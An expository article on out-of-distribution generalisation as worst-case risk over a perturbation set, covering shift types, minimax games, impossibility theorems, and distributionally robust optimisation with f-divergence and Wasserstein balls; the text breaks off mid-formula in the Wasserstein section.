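# Out-of-distribution generalisation as worst-case performance over a perturbation set

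## The worst-case objective and its terms

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the performance of a machine-learning model on data from a different source than its training data. Most learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, so a model that does well on enough training examples will also do well on test examples. This assumption often fails in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the examples of a medical model moved from one hospital to another and a vision system used with a new camera in a new climate. The task stays the same, but low error in training no longer guarantees low error in use.

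No predictor does well on every conceivable test distribution, so a researcher has to say which ones matter. The standard way is to specify a set of possible test distributions, called the perturbation set, and judge a model by its worst performance on any of them.

### Domains, risk and shift

A domain, or environment, is a data-generating distribution $P_e$ over inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, indexed by $e$. If $X$ is a scan and $Y$ is whether the patient has a disease, each hospital is a domain, because each has its own patients, machines and practices. The training domains are the ones the developer has labelled data from.

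A predictor $f$ turns an input into a guess at the target, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad the guess is. The risk of $f$ on domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. A risk of 0.05 at a hospital means one mistake in every twenty scans.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools all the training data and minimises the average loss. Each domain counts in proportion to the examples it contributes, so a hospital that supplies 95% of the scans largely determines what the model learns. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) argues that ERM is essentially the best method available if the test domains come from the same population of domains as the training ones, only average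 performance matters, and the developer knows nothing else about the problem. This argument does not apply when there are two or three training domains and the test domain is unlike any of them.

Domains can differ in either factor of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$. Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution, $P(X)$, while the relation of target to input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays fixed. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients under fifty and on 20% of older patients. Its risk is 0.038 in a hospital where 90% of patients are under fifty, and 0.11 in an otherwise similar hospital where half are. The disease presents the same way in both hospitals, and the risk is higher in the second only because more of its patients are older.

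Concept shift is a change in the second factor, the distribution of the target given the input. Suppose one hospital uses a portable scanner only for patients too ill to move, while another uses it for everyone. When the image alone leaves the diagnosis in doubt, disease is more likely at the first hospital than at the second, even for the same scan with the same portable-scanner mark. The two kinds of shift can occur together. If the disease causes the symptoms and becomes more common, both the mix of symptoms and the probability of disease given a particular symptom will usually change.

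The type of a distribution shift depends on which features count as the input. Zhao describes a toy problem with two features. The first determines the label in every domain, and the second agrees with the label with a probability $p_e$ that varies between domains. If the input includes both features, the relation between input and label never changes, so this is covariate shift. If the input is only the second feature, the relation does change, and the feature is called spurious. A predictor that uses only this feature has an error rate of $1-p_e$, which is 0.1 where $p_e$ is 0.9 and 0.9 where $p_e$ is 0.1. Zhao also warns that naming a type of shift is not evidence that the part assumed to be stable is in fact stable.

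### The objective

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the perturbation set. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its largest risk on any domain in $\mathcal{F}$, and the objective is to make that as small as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}}\;R_e(f).$$

The formula works from the inside out. For each predictor, find the risk on every domain in the set and keep the largest; then choose the predictor whose largest risk is smallest. (An infinite set may have no largest risk, in which case the supremum, the least upper bound, takes the place of the maximum.)

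Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, state the objective in this form for domain generalisation, where the developer has data from the training domains but no test data, labelled or unlabelled. This is stricter than domain adaptation, where the developer often has unlabelled test inputs and can measure how much they differ from the training inputs. In domain generalisation, the developer has to build any beliefs about the test domain into $\mathcal{F}$. Krueger and colleagues write that the choice of set "encodes our assumptions", and they propose using the differences among the training domains to inform it.

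The maximum over $\mathcal{F}$ usually covers domains that nobody has sampled, so a developer cannot compute it without further assumptions, however much training data they have. Arjovsky therefore distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method. Robust optimisation minimises the largest risk on the training domains, which is an obvious way to pursue the goal, but a model can be robust across those domains and still fail badly elsewhere in $\mathcal{F}$.

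A small example shows how much the worst-case objective depends on the perturbation set. Krueger and colleagues cite an image-recognition model that failed on cows on the beach because it had learned to rely on background features such as a grassy field. The example here uses invented numbers to compare two such classifiers, one that uses the background and one that uses the animal's shape.

| Classifier | Risk on grass | Risk on beaches | Worst case over {grass} | Worst case over {grass, beach} |
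|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shape | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The objective selects the background classifier when $\mathcal{F}$ = {grass} and the shape classifier when $\mathcal{F}$ = {grass, beach}. Suppose 95% of the training pictures show grass and 5% show beaches, which is enough to estimate all four risks. The data still support either choice of $\mathcal{F}$, because they don't determine where people will use the classifier. ERM would select the background classifier, whose average risk on the pooled pictures is 0.0775, compared with 0.15 for the shape classifier. Without any beach pictures, the developer also wouldn't know that the background classifier's risk on beaches is 0.60.

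Image models still have this weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text, on Waterbirds, a benchmark that shows water birds and land birds against water and land backgrounds. Without any training on the task, CLIP averaged 74.5% accuracy but scored 51.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. With two possible answers, the lower figures are barely better than guessing. If $\mathcal{F}$ consists of the four combinations, the worst-case risks are 0.487 for CLIP and 0.491 for SigLIP 2.

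Zaazou and Thomas raised the worst figure above 90% by first training the model on birds pasted onto many random backgrounds. This worked even when every bird in the labelled task data stood against its usual background. The model could not have learned from those data that backgrounds vary independently of birds. Zaazou and Thomas supplied that assumption when they made the pasted images.

### A game against an adversary

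One can read the objective as a game between a developer and an adversary. The developer first commits to a predictor. The adversary sees the predictor and picks the domain in $\mathcal{F}$ where it does worst. The adversary would pick the beach if the developer chose the background classifier, so a developer who foresees this chooses the shape classifier.

The order in which the developer and the adversary move can change the risk a great deal. Suppose the shape classifier is replaced with one that looks for sand, which has a risk of 0.60 on grass and 0.05 on beaches. If the adversary chose the domain first, the developer could match the classifier to it and the risk would be only 0.05. When the developer chooses first, the adversary can pick the domain where that classifier does worst, so the risk is 0.60 with either classifier.

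The game comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, although in Wald's version neither player sees the other's choice and both may randomise. If the developer tosses a fair coin for each picture to decide which of the two background-reading classifiers to use, the expected risk is 0.325 on either domain. If the adversary tosses a fair coin between grass and beach, the developer cannot get the expected risk below 0.325, so neither side gains by learning the other's strategy. John von Neumann proved that this balance always exists when both players have finitely many options. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives an example with infinitely many options in which it does not. Perturbation sets are often infinite, so this balance is not guaranteed. Letting the adversary move second is the cautious convention because the resulting figure is an upper bound on the risk for every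 domain in the set, however the test domain arises.

Few test domains come from an opponent trying to make the model fail. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, are an exception. Wald conceded that one can hardly say Nature wants to do harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown.

Wald outlined his theory in 1939 and recognised its link with game theory in 1945. A biographical entry at the University of St Andrews credits him with the principle of minimising the maximum risk, and mentions a disagreement over how much it owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's theory takes the class of possible distributions as given, but in domain generalisation researchers have to choose it, and that is most of the difficulty.

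*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces how the same idea developed separately in operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Soyster proposed guarding against the worst value of an unknown parameter within a fixed set, which was the starting point of robust optimisation. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the parameter values with distributions. These fields gave the perturbation set its other names: uncertainty set, ambiguity set and robustness set.

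### Why the worst case, and what a larger set costs

A developer who knows how often each test domain will occur should minimise the average risk over domains instead of the maximum. If a fraction $q$ of future pictures show beaches, the background classifier has an average risk of $0.05+0.55q$, and the shape classifier is better only when $q$ exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Arjovsky argues that knowledge about future domains rarely takes the form of a probability distribution, and that even when it does, the calculation is often intractable.

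The hardest domain dominates the maximum, as Arjovsky acknowledges. If night-time pictures are added to the cow example and both classifiers have a risk of 0.70 on them, both have a worst-case risk of 0.70. The objective then ranks them equally, although the background classifier is far worse on beaches. One remedy is to subtract a baseline from each domain's risk before taking the maximum. If the baseline in each domain is the better classifier's risk, the largest excess is 0.45 for the background classifier and 0.10 for the shape classifier, so the objective again favours the shape classifier. The result then depends on the baselines as well as on the perturbation set.

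A cautious developer might still be tempted to make $\mathcal{F}$ as large as possible. This has a cost, and the proof is short. Let $V(\mathcal{F})$ be the smallest worst-case risk that any available predictor achieves over $\mathcal{F}$. Let $\mathcal{F}'$ be a larger set that contains $\mathcal{F}$, and let $f'$ be the best predictor for $\mathcal{F}'$. Then

$$V(\mathcal{F}')=\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}'}R_e(f')\;\ge\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}}R_e(f')\;\ge\;V(\mathcal{F}).$$

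The first inequality holds because adding domains cannot lower a maximum. The second holds because $V(\mathcal{F})$ is by definition the lowest worst-case risk that any predictor achieves on $\mathcal{F}$. Enlarging the set therefore cannot lower the best achievable worst-case risk.

The middle term is the worst-case risk of the new predictor on the old domains. It is at least as high as the old predictor's, so a guarantee over more domains can mean more risk on the original ones. In the cow example, adding beaches to the set raises the optimum from 0.05 to 0.15. The developer accepts 0.10 more risk on grass in exchange for 0.45 less on beaches.

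Enlarging the perturbation set can leave the best predictor's performance on the original domain unchanged. In Arjovsky's version of the cow example, the animal's shape identifies it perfectly, so one predictor is best on every background, however many the set includes. Models trained on limited data may still rely on the background, but then they have failed to find the best predictor. The inequality also applies only to exact optima, which training on a finite sample does not reach. Kuhn and colleagues note that several popular regularisers, penalties that discourage a model from fitting its sample too closely, are equivalent to guarding against a set of nearby distributions. Training against a somewhat larger set can therefore improve a model even on the domain its training data came from.

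Beyond that point, enlarging the set increases risk on the inputs that do appear, and many formulations include a parameter to control its size. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), for example, $\gamma$ sets how large a class of perturbations the predictor must withstand. According to Zhao, a set that is too large makes the objective impossible, and one that is too narrow can leave out the shift that matters in use. For the cow classifier, including beaches that never appear adds 0.10 to the risk on every picture of grass, while leaving out beaches that do appear results in a risk of 0.60 on each beach picture.

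## Allowing every possible test domain

The most cautious choice is a perturbation set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains every distribution over inputs and targets. The worst-case objective is then useless for choosing a predictor, and the proof is short.

Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and risk is the error rate. For any deterministic predictor $f$, some domain in $\mathcal{F}$ gives every input $x$ the label $1-f(x)$. The predictor is wrong on every input in that domain, so its worst-case risk is 1. The objective therefore gives the same score to a diagnostic model trained on a million scans and one that reports disease in every patient.

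Randomising can reduce the worst-case risk to 1/2, but no further. Suppose a predictor answers 1 with probability $p(x)$ on input $x$. It errs with probability $1-p(x)$ if the correct label is 1 and $p(x)$ if the correct label is 0, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. The adversary can choose a domain that contains only this input, with whichever label is worse for the predictor, so the worst-case risk is at least 1/2. Only a predictor that tosses a fair coin for every input achieves 1/2, so the best predictor over all distributions ignores both the input and the training data.

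Subtracting a baseline does not help here, although it did when night-time pictures dominated the maximum. In the domain with reversed labels, the predictor that reverses all of $f$'s answers makes no errors, so the baseline is 0 and the excess risk of $f$ is still 1.

Averaging over domains fails too, unless some labellings are more likely than others. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, consider a finite set of inputs and every possible way to label them. Suppose three inputs are missing from the training data. There are eight ways to label them. Whatever answers a classifier gives, it makes no errors under one labelling, one error under three, two errors under three and three errors under one, so its average error rate is 1/2. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that the possible labellings include those produced by tossing a coin for each input, where the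 label of one input carries no information about any other. They conclude that learning is possible only if one excludes such cases, for example by assuming that nearby inputs tend to have the same label.

### Labels on unseen inputs

The worst-case risk is still 1, or 1/2 with coin tosses, even if the adversary cannot reverse labels that the developer has already observed. Suppose that every domain in $\mathcal{F}$ agrees with the training domains on the label of any input the training domains can produce, and that the predictor has learned all of these labels perfectly. A test domain may still consist entirely of other inputs, and the adversary can reverse the labels there.

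The developer gains something only by restricting $\mathcal{F}$ further. If new inputs make up at most 10% of any test domain, the worst-case risk falls to 0.10, or to 0.05 if the predictor chooses labels for the new inputs by coin toss.

The same difficulty arises when the target is a number. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) analyses a model in which the target is an unknown function of the input, the same in every domain, plus noise. Suppose the function can be any continuous one, and the developer knows it exactly over the training range, from 0 to 1. If test inputs can fall in some interval outside that range, then for every predictor and every number $c$, there is a function consistent with the training data for which the predictor's worst-case squared error exceeds the best achievable value by at least $c$. This is because a continuous function can match the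 known values up to the edge of the training range and then rise or fall arbitrarily steeply.

Limiting the function's steepness changes the result. Suppose the slope is at most $K$ in size, and every test input is within $\delta$ of the nearest training input. Two functions that agree on the training inputs can then differ by at most $2K\delta$ on a test input, because one may rise by $K\delta$ while the other falls by $K\delta$. If the noise is also unrelated to the input in every test domain, the excess worst-case risk is at most $4K^2\delta^2$. For $K=2$, this bound is 0.16 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at a distance of 0.5. If the function has to be a straight line, its values between 0 and 1 determine it everywhere, so the test inputs can be arbitrarily far away. Whether a test domain is manageable therefore depends on which assumptions connect it to the training data, and not only on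 its distance from them.

### When unlabelled test data are available

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions make learning possible when the developer also has unlabelled test inputs. They considered three: covariate shift, similar distributions of training and test inputs, and the existence of a classifier, within a class chosen beforehand, that has a low error rate in both domains. Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough. They proved that covariate shift cannot replace either one.

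One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. The training domain contains the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test domain contains the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which assign label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. If the points are closely spaced, every interval contains almost the same share of each domain, so the two input distributions are very similar by the measure that matters for thresholds. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no point has two labels. Each domain has a threshold that fits it perfectly, but any threshold that fits the training domain perfectly is wrong on nearly every test point.

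This becomes an impossibility proof if the even-numbered points could instead all have label 0. A deterministic algorithm returns the same classifier in both cases, because the labelled odd points and the unlabelled even points are the same. If that classifier assigns label 1 to 30% of the even points, its error rate is 0.7 when their labels are all 1 and 0.3 when they are all 0. The two error rates always sum to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for every algorithm, and for any number of labelled and unlabelled examples, some labelling gives an error rate of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

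This proof uses a perturbation set with only two members. Shrinking $\mathcal{F}$ therefore doesn't help if it still contains two domains with opposite labels for which the developer would have the same data.

The same problem affects reweighting, a common method for covariate shift in which the developer gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. In an example from the same paper, with numbers added here, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are labelled 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 elsewhere. The test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the training domain is at 0.7 and errs only on the last tenth of the line. If the test labels are 1, as in training, this threshold is wrong on every test input, while reweighting leads to a threshold that is right on all of them. If the test labels are 0, the results are reversed. The unlabelled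 test inputs are identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which method to use. The case with test labels of 0 violates covariate shift as described, but Ben-David and colleagues restore it by interleaving training and test points in the last tenth.

The training and test points never coincide in these constructions, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every point a tiny probability in both domains would not change the outcome. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to turn up in both samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the two domains are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which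 are often much cheaper than labels. Unlabelled data can therefore be valuable once the developer has made an assumption that links the domains.

### The classical no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, the best-known impossibility result in learning theory, has a different cause, since its training and test examples come from the same distribution. In the version given in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), for any algorithm that learns from $m$ examples and any input space with more than $2m$ inputs, there is a distribution that some function labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm's error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

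The proof is an averaging argument, and Hazan (2019) gives a short version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*. It uses $2m$ equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. The algorithm sees at most half of them. On each of the others it is wrong with probability 1/2 whatever it does, so its expected error rate is at least 1/4. This is an average over labellings, so at least one labelling gives an expected error rate of 1/4 or more. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the error rate under that labelling must be at least 1/8 on at least a seventh of training samples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add that the bound of 1/4 rises towards 1/2 as the input space grows, reaching 0.45 when there are ten times as many inputs as examples. Hirata (2025) has formalised the textbook theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

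The usual remedy is to restrict the hypothesis class, the set of functions that the developer considers possible, for example to thresholds on a line. If some threshold labels every input correctly, then by a formula in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 74 examples are enough to get the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. Yet thresholds failed on the odd and even points, so a restriction that makes learning easy within one distribution may not help when the distribution changes.

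### Training on one region and testing on the rest

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, show that this problem is general and that restricting the hypothesis class does not solve it unless the restriction leaves almost nothing to learn. Their setting is otherwise favourable to the developer. The inputs form an infinite list, and one function from a known hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ labels every input 0 or 1, without noise. The algorithm receives every label in the region it trains on, so small samples are not a problem there.

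That region grows in steps. A hierarchy is a sequence of finite sets of inputs

$$\mathcal{X}_1\subsetneq\mathcal{X}_2\subsetneq\mathcal{X}_3\subsetneq\cdots$$

that eventually includes every input. At level $n$ the algorithm receives the labels on $\mathcal{X}_n$ and has to return the correct function for the whole input space. The sets might be successive hospitals, or problems in order of difficulty. Yang and colleagues ask how many levels the algorithm needs before its answer is correct and stays correct.

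The strength of a guarantee depends on what one must know before stating the number of levels. The table gives the exact condition for each strength when $\mathcal{H}$ has more than two members.

| The number of levels may depend on | Condition for a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Both the true function and the hierarchy | $\mathcal{H}$ is countable |
| The hierarchy only | $\mathcal{H}$ is finite |
| The true function only | The input space is finite |
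| Neither | The input space is finite |

A class of functions is countable if one can write its members in a list, even an endless one. An algorithm can then always return the first function on the list that fits the labels so far. Each wrong function ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with a label, and once all of them have, the algorithm returns the true function. The data may never confirm this, however. Suppose the list starts with the function that is 0 everywhere, followed by all the functions that are 1 on a single input. If the true function is 0 everywhere, the algorithm returns it from the start, but no finite amount of data can rule out a 1 on an input not yet seen.

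One number of levels can work for every function in the class only if the labels at that level distinguish every pair of functions. A finite set of inputs has only finitely many possible labellings, so the class must be finite.

The results in the last two rows of the table rule out any guarantee that holds for all hierarchies on an infinite input space. The proof needs only three functions, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$:

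1. At every input, at least two of the three functions agree, because there are only two labels.
2. Every input therefore belongs to at least one of three sets: where $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree, where $h_1$ and $h_3$ agree, or where $h_2$ and $h_3$ agree. Three finite sets cannot cover an infinite space, so some pair, say $f$ and $g$, agrees on infinitely many inputs.
3. For any number $M$, an adversary can build a hierarchy whose first $M$ levels contain only inputs on which $f$ and $g$ agree.
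4. At level $M$ the algorithm receives the same data whether the true function is $f$ or $g$. It returns one answer, which cannot equal both.

The problem remains even if the number of levels depends on the true function, because the adversary can choose $M$ to be larger than the numbers promised for $f$ and for $g$.

For example, let the inputs be the positive integers. Let $h_1$ be 0 everywhere, let $h_2$ be 1 only on even numbers, and let $h_3$ be 1 only on multiples of three. If the integers arrive in their usual order, the labels of 1, 2 and 3 are enough to identify the function. If the first million inputs are all odd, the algorithm still cannot distinguish $h_1$ from $h_2$ after receiving all their labels. The only exceptions to the theorem are classes with a single function and pairs of functions that agree on only finitely many inputs, such as "even" and "odd", which one label is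 enough to distinguish.

In the classical theorem, the algorithm fails because too many functions are possible, and restricting the class can solve the problem. Here it fails even with only three functions. When training and test data come from the same distribution, a distinction that rarely appears in training rarely matters in testing either. If few training inputs are even, few test inputs are, so confusing $h_1$ with $h_2$ adds little test error. With a hierarchy, a distinction that is rare in training can still matter in testing. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for domain generalisation has to depend on the hypothesis class and the hierarchy together.

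### Short strings and long ones

The paper's main example is length generalisation, in which a model trains on short inputs and has to handle longer ones. A model may fit five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. For length generalisation, $\mathcal{X}_N$ contains every string of up to $N$ symbols, and the question is how large $N$ has to be.

Useful answers exist for this hierarchy. Yang and colleagues report a result by Chen and others for finite automata, which are machines that process a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If an automaton with at most $q$ states can compute the correct rule, strings of length up to $2q-2$ are enough to identify the rule. For five states, that is up to eight symbols. For linear context-free grammars, a richer family of rules, no computer program can calculate a sufficient length from the size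 of the grammar.

These bounds depend on ordering the strings by length. For example, a two-state automaton can compute either the rule "contains an odd number of 1s" or the rule "contains at least one 1". The rules disagree on the string 11, so an algorithm that sees all strings of length two can tell them apart. But they agree on every string that contains at most one 1, however long it is, so no number of such strings is enough to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues prove that for any infinite countable class, any measure of its functions' complexity and any growth rate fixed in advance, some hierarchy makes the required level grow faster with complexity than that rate. A proof that a transformer generalises from short strings to long ones therefore does not show that it generalises from easy theorems to hard ones, or from short plans to long ones.

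### How much depends on exact identification

Exact identification is demanding because an algorithm fails if it mislabels even one of infinitely many inputs. Suppose the true function is 1 on a single unknown integer and 0 elsewhere, and the algorithm sees the integers in order, learning each label after predicting it. An algorithm that predicts 0 until the 1 appears makes at most one mistake, but no fixed number of levels is enough to identify every function in this class.

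Yang and colleagues therefore also consider approximate success, which requires only a small error rate on a fixed test distribution $P$. For a known hierarchy, an algorithm can achieve this without any restriction on the hypothesis class. If it fits all the labels so far, it can err only on inputs it hasn't seen, and their total probability under $P$ shrinks to zero as the hierarchy grows.

A bound that holds for every hierarchy is still impossible if $P$ gives every input some probability and the class has more than two functions. The adversary again starts with inputs on which $f$ and $g$ agree. Let $\Delta$ be the probability under $P$ of the inputs on which they disagree. The algorithm's answer on each of those inputs is wrong about $f$ or $g$, so after any number of levels its two possible error rates sum to at least $\Delta$, and one of them is at least $\Delta/2$.

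How much this matters depends on $\Delta$. Suppose $P$ gives the integer $n$ a probability of $2^{-n}$. Even numbers then have a total probability of 1/3, so a predictor that can't distinguish "0 everywhere" from "1 on even numbers" has an error rate of at least 1/6 for one of them. But if the three possible functions are 0 everywhere, 1 only on the integer 20, and 1 only on the integer 21, any two of them disagree with probability less than two in a million. The theorem still applies, but few developers would care about an error this small. It shows that some error can persist indefinitely, not that the error is large. The error becomes large again if the adversary can also choose the test distribution, as in the worst-case objective. The adversary can then test only an input on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, and a deterministic predictor has a risk of 1 for one of the two functions.

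The paper also replaces hierarchies with random sampling. If the training distribution gives every input some probability and the class is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for every function in the class and any test distribution. By the bound in the proof, three functions need about 480 examples for 95% confidence if every pair disagrees on at least 1% of training draws, and about 48,000 if that minimum is 0.01%. If the training distribution can omit inputs, the guarantee fails for any class of three or more functions, even when infinitely many inputs can appear in training. For some such training distribution, every algorithm has a true function on which its error rate stays above a fixed positive level with probability at least 1/2, however many examples it receives.

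All these negative results rely on a hierarchy or training distribution built to be unhelpful. They do not show that real domains arrive in such an order, and the automata bounds show that a natural order can be very informative. Restricting the kind of evidence can also help. Suppose each possible function labels the points on one line 1 and all other points 0, and the algorithm receives only points labelled 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so any two distinct examples identify the line, although there are infinitely many candidates. If points labelled 0 were allowed too, an adversary could begin with a million points that lie on neither of two candidate lines, which would not help the algorithm choose between them.

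Some researchers respond to impossibility results with competitive guarantees, which compare a method with a rival instead of bounding its risk. A developer who wants a useful bound on risk still has to exclude some domains from $\mathcal{F}$.

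## Distributions near a single training distribution

The simplest way to exclude domains is by distance. A developer with data from one distribution $P$ chooses how to measure the distance from $P$ to other distributions, and sets a radius. The perturbation set $\mathcal{F}$ is then the ball of all distributions within that radius of $P$.

The radius limits how much an adversary can change, and the measure of distance determines what kind of change is possible. Under some measures the adversary can only make certain training examples more common, while under others it can alter the inputs themselves. If neither kind of ball matches the changes a developer expects, the developer can try to learn typical changes from data.

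### Reweighting the training examples

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities, $r(x,y)=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. Where this ratio is 5, an example is five times as common under the new distribution $Q$ as under $P$. The divergence is the average under $P$ of a convex function of the ratio. With $\phi$ for that function, since $f$ already stands for the predictor,

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi(r(X,Y))\big],\qquad \phi(1)=0.$$

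If $Q$ equals $P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives three well-known cases: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $\phi(u)=u\log u$; Pearson's divergence, where $\phi(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$; and the total variation distance, where $\phi(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, rewrite the worst-case objective over an f-divergence ball of radius $\delta$ as a choice of weights:

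$$\min_f\;\max_{r\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(X,Y)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(r)]\le\delta,\;\;\mathbb{E}_P[r]=1.$$

On a finite sample, the adversary weights the training examples, giving the largest weights to those with the highest loss and keeping the average weight at 1. The weights grow exponentially with the loss under the KL divergence, while under Pearson's divergence they grow linearly as long as none reaches zero.

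No distribution in an f-divergence ball includes inputs that the training distribution lacks, because reweighting leaves a probability of zero at zero. If a hospital has only one type of scanner, the distributions in a ball around its data include no images from another type, however large the radius. The ball allows some concept shift, since the adversary reweights pairs of inputs and labels. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain scan have the disease. If the adversary gives the diseased patients five times the weight of the healthy ones, the probability of disease given that scan rises to about 36%. However, the adversary cannot give a scan a label that the scan never has in training.

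Hu and colleagues proved that when risk is the error rate, ranking classifiers by their worst-case risk over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary risk on $P$. With this loss, each example contributes either 0 or 1. All errors therefore count equally, and giving them unequal weights would only use up more of the permitted divergence. The adversary does best with one weight for every error and another for every correct answer, so the worst-case risk depends only on the overall error rate $R$.

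The set in which no example's weight exceeds $1/a$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1, makes this easy to calculate. It contains every distribution that could describe a subgroup making up at least a share $a$ of the training population. The adversary gives each error the maximum weight, so errors have a total probability of $R/a$, unless this is more than 1. The worst-case error rate is therefore

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{R}{a}\right).$$

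With $a=0.2$, the maximum weight is 5, so a classifier's worst-case error rate is five times its error rate on the training distribution, up to a maximum of 1. For example, error rates of 0.05 and 0.08 become worst-case error rates of 0.25 and 0.40. The order of the classifiers is the same under both measures, except that all classifiers with an error rate of 0.2 or more on the training distribution tie with a worst-case error rate of 1.

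The figure of 0.25 is still a valid bound for every subgroup of that size, and no classifier with a higher training error has a smaller bound. But a developer who uses the worst-case error rate to choose between models or to set their hyperparameters will make the same choices as one who ignores distribution shift.

One of two explanations Hu and colleagues give is that training and testing use different losses. The error rate is hard to minimise directly, so developers train classifiers with a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss. A classifier that is robust in terms of the substitute may not be robust in terms of errors. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust objective leads to the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data, any solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training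 with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. At a stationary point, small changes to the model bring no first-order improvement. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. Regression usually uses the same loss in training and testing, so its robustness can be real, although the sensitivity to outliers remains.

Their other explanation is that the adversary has too much freedom, because the weight on one example does not constrain the weight on any other. They propose that the developer sort the training examples into groups and allow the adversary to reweight only whole groups. The groups might be classes, subtypes of a class, or examples collected at the same time or place. The developer then assumes that the groups may become more or less common but the distribution within each stays the same.

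This can change how two classifiers rank. Suppose ten hospitals each supply 10% of the scans, and no weight can exceed 5. Classifier A is wrong on half the scans from one hospital and on none from the other nine, while classifier B is wrong on 8% of the scans from every hospital.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Worst case, weights on single scans | Worst case, weights on hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
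| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

A has lower ordinary error than B, and it also has lower worst-case error if the adversary can reweight individual scans. An adversary that can only reweight whole hospitals can increase the weight on the hospital where A does badly from 10% to 50%, but it cannot increase B's error.

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, the unstructured ball and the grouped version on eight datasets, using linear models, the KL divergence and a radius of 0.5. They grouped the examples by class on all eight and by subtype on four, which gave twelve comparisons. The unstructured ball had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training in all twelve. The grouped version had the lowest worst-case error over groups in eleven and roughly tied with ordinary training in the other. On a dataset of blood donors grouped by class, the worst-case error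 was 62.3% for ordinary training, 53.5% for the unstructured ball and 36.7% for the grouped version, but the grouped version raised ordinary error from 22.4% to 33.4%. The tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so they confirm that the method achieves its objective but don't establish whether real shifts follow the chosen groups.

A less restrictive way to limit the adversary is to let it reweight the inputs but not change the distribution of labels given the inputs, so that only covariate shift is possible. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) tests this on a shift that neither perturbation set was designed for. It trains a model to predict wine quality on red wines and tests it on white ones. Reweighting only the inputs reduced the loss on white wines overall and on their worst subgroups. Methods that reweighted inputs and labels together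 did not handle this shift well.

### Moving the inputs

Suppose a new scanner makes every image 1% brighter, so that no image from it exactly matches an old one. The new distribution is outside every f-divergence ball, although the change is trivial. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let a transport plan $\pi$ specify how much probability goes from each point $u$ to each point $v$. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is

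$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

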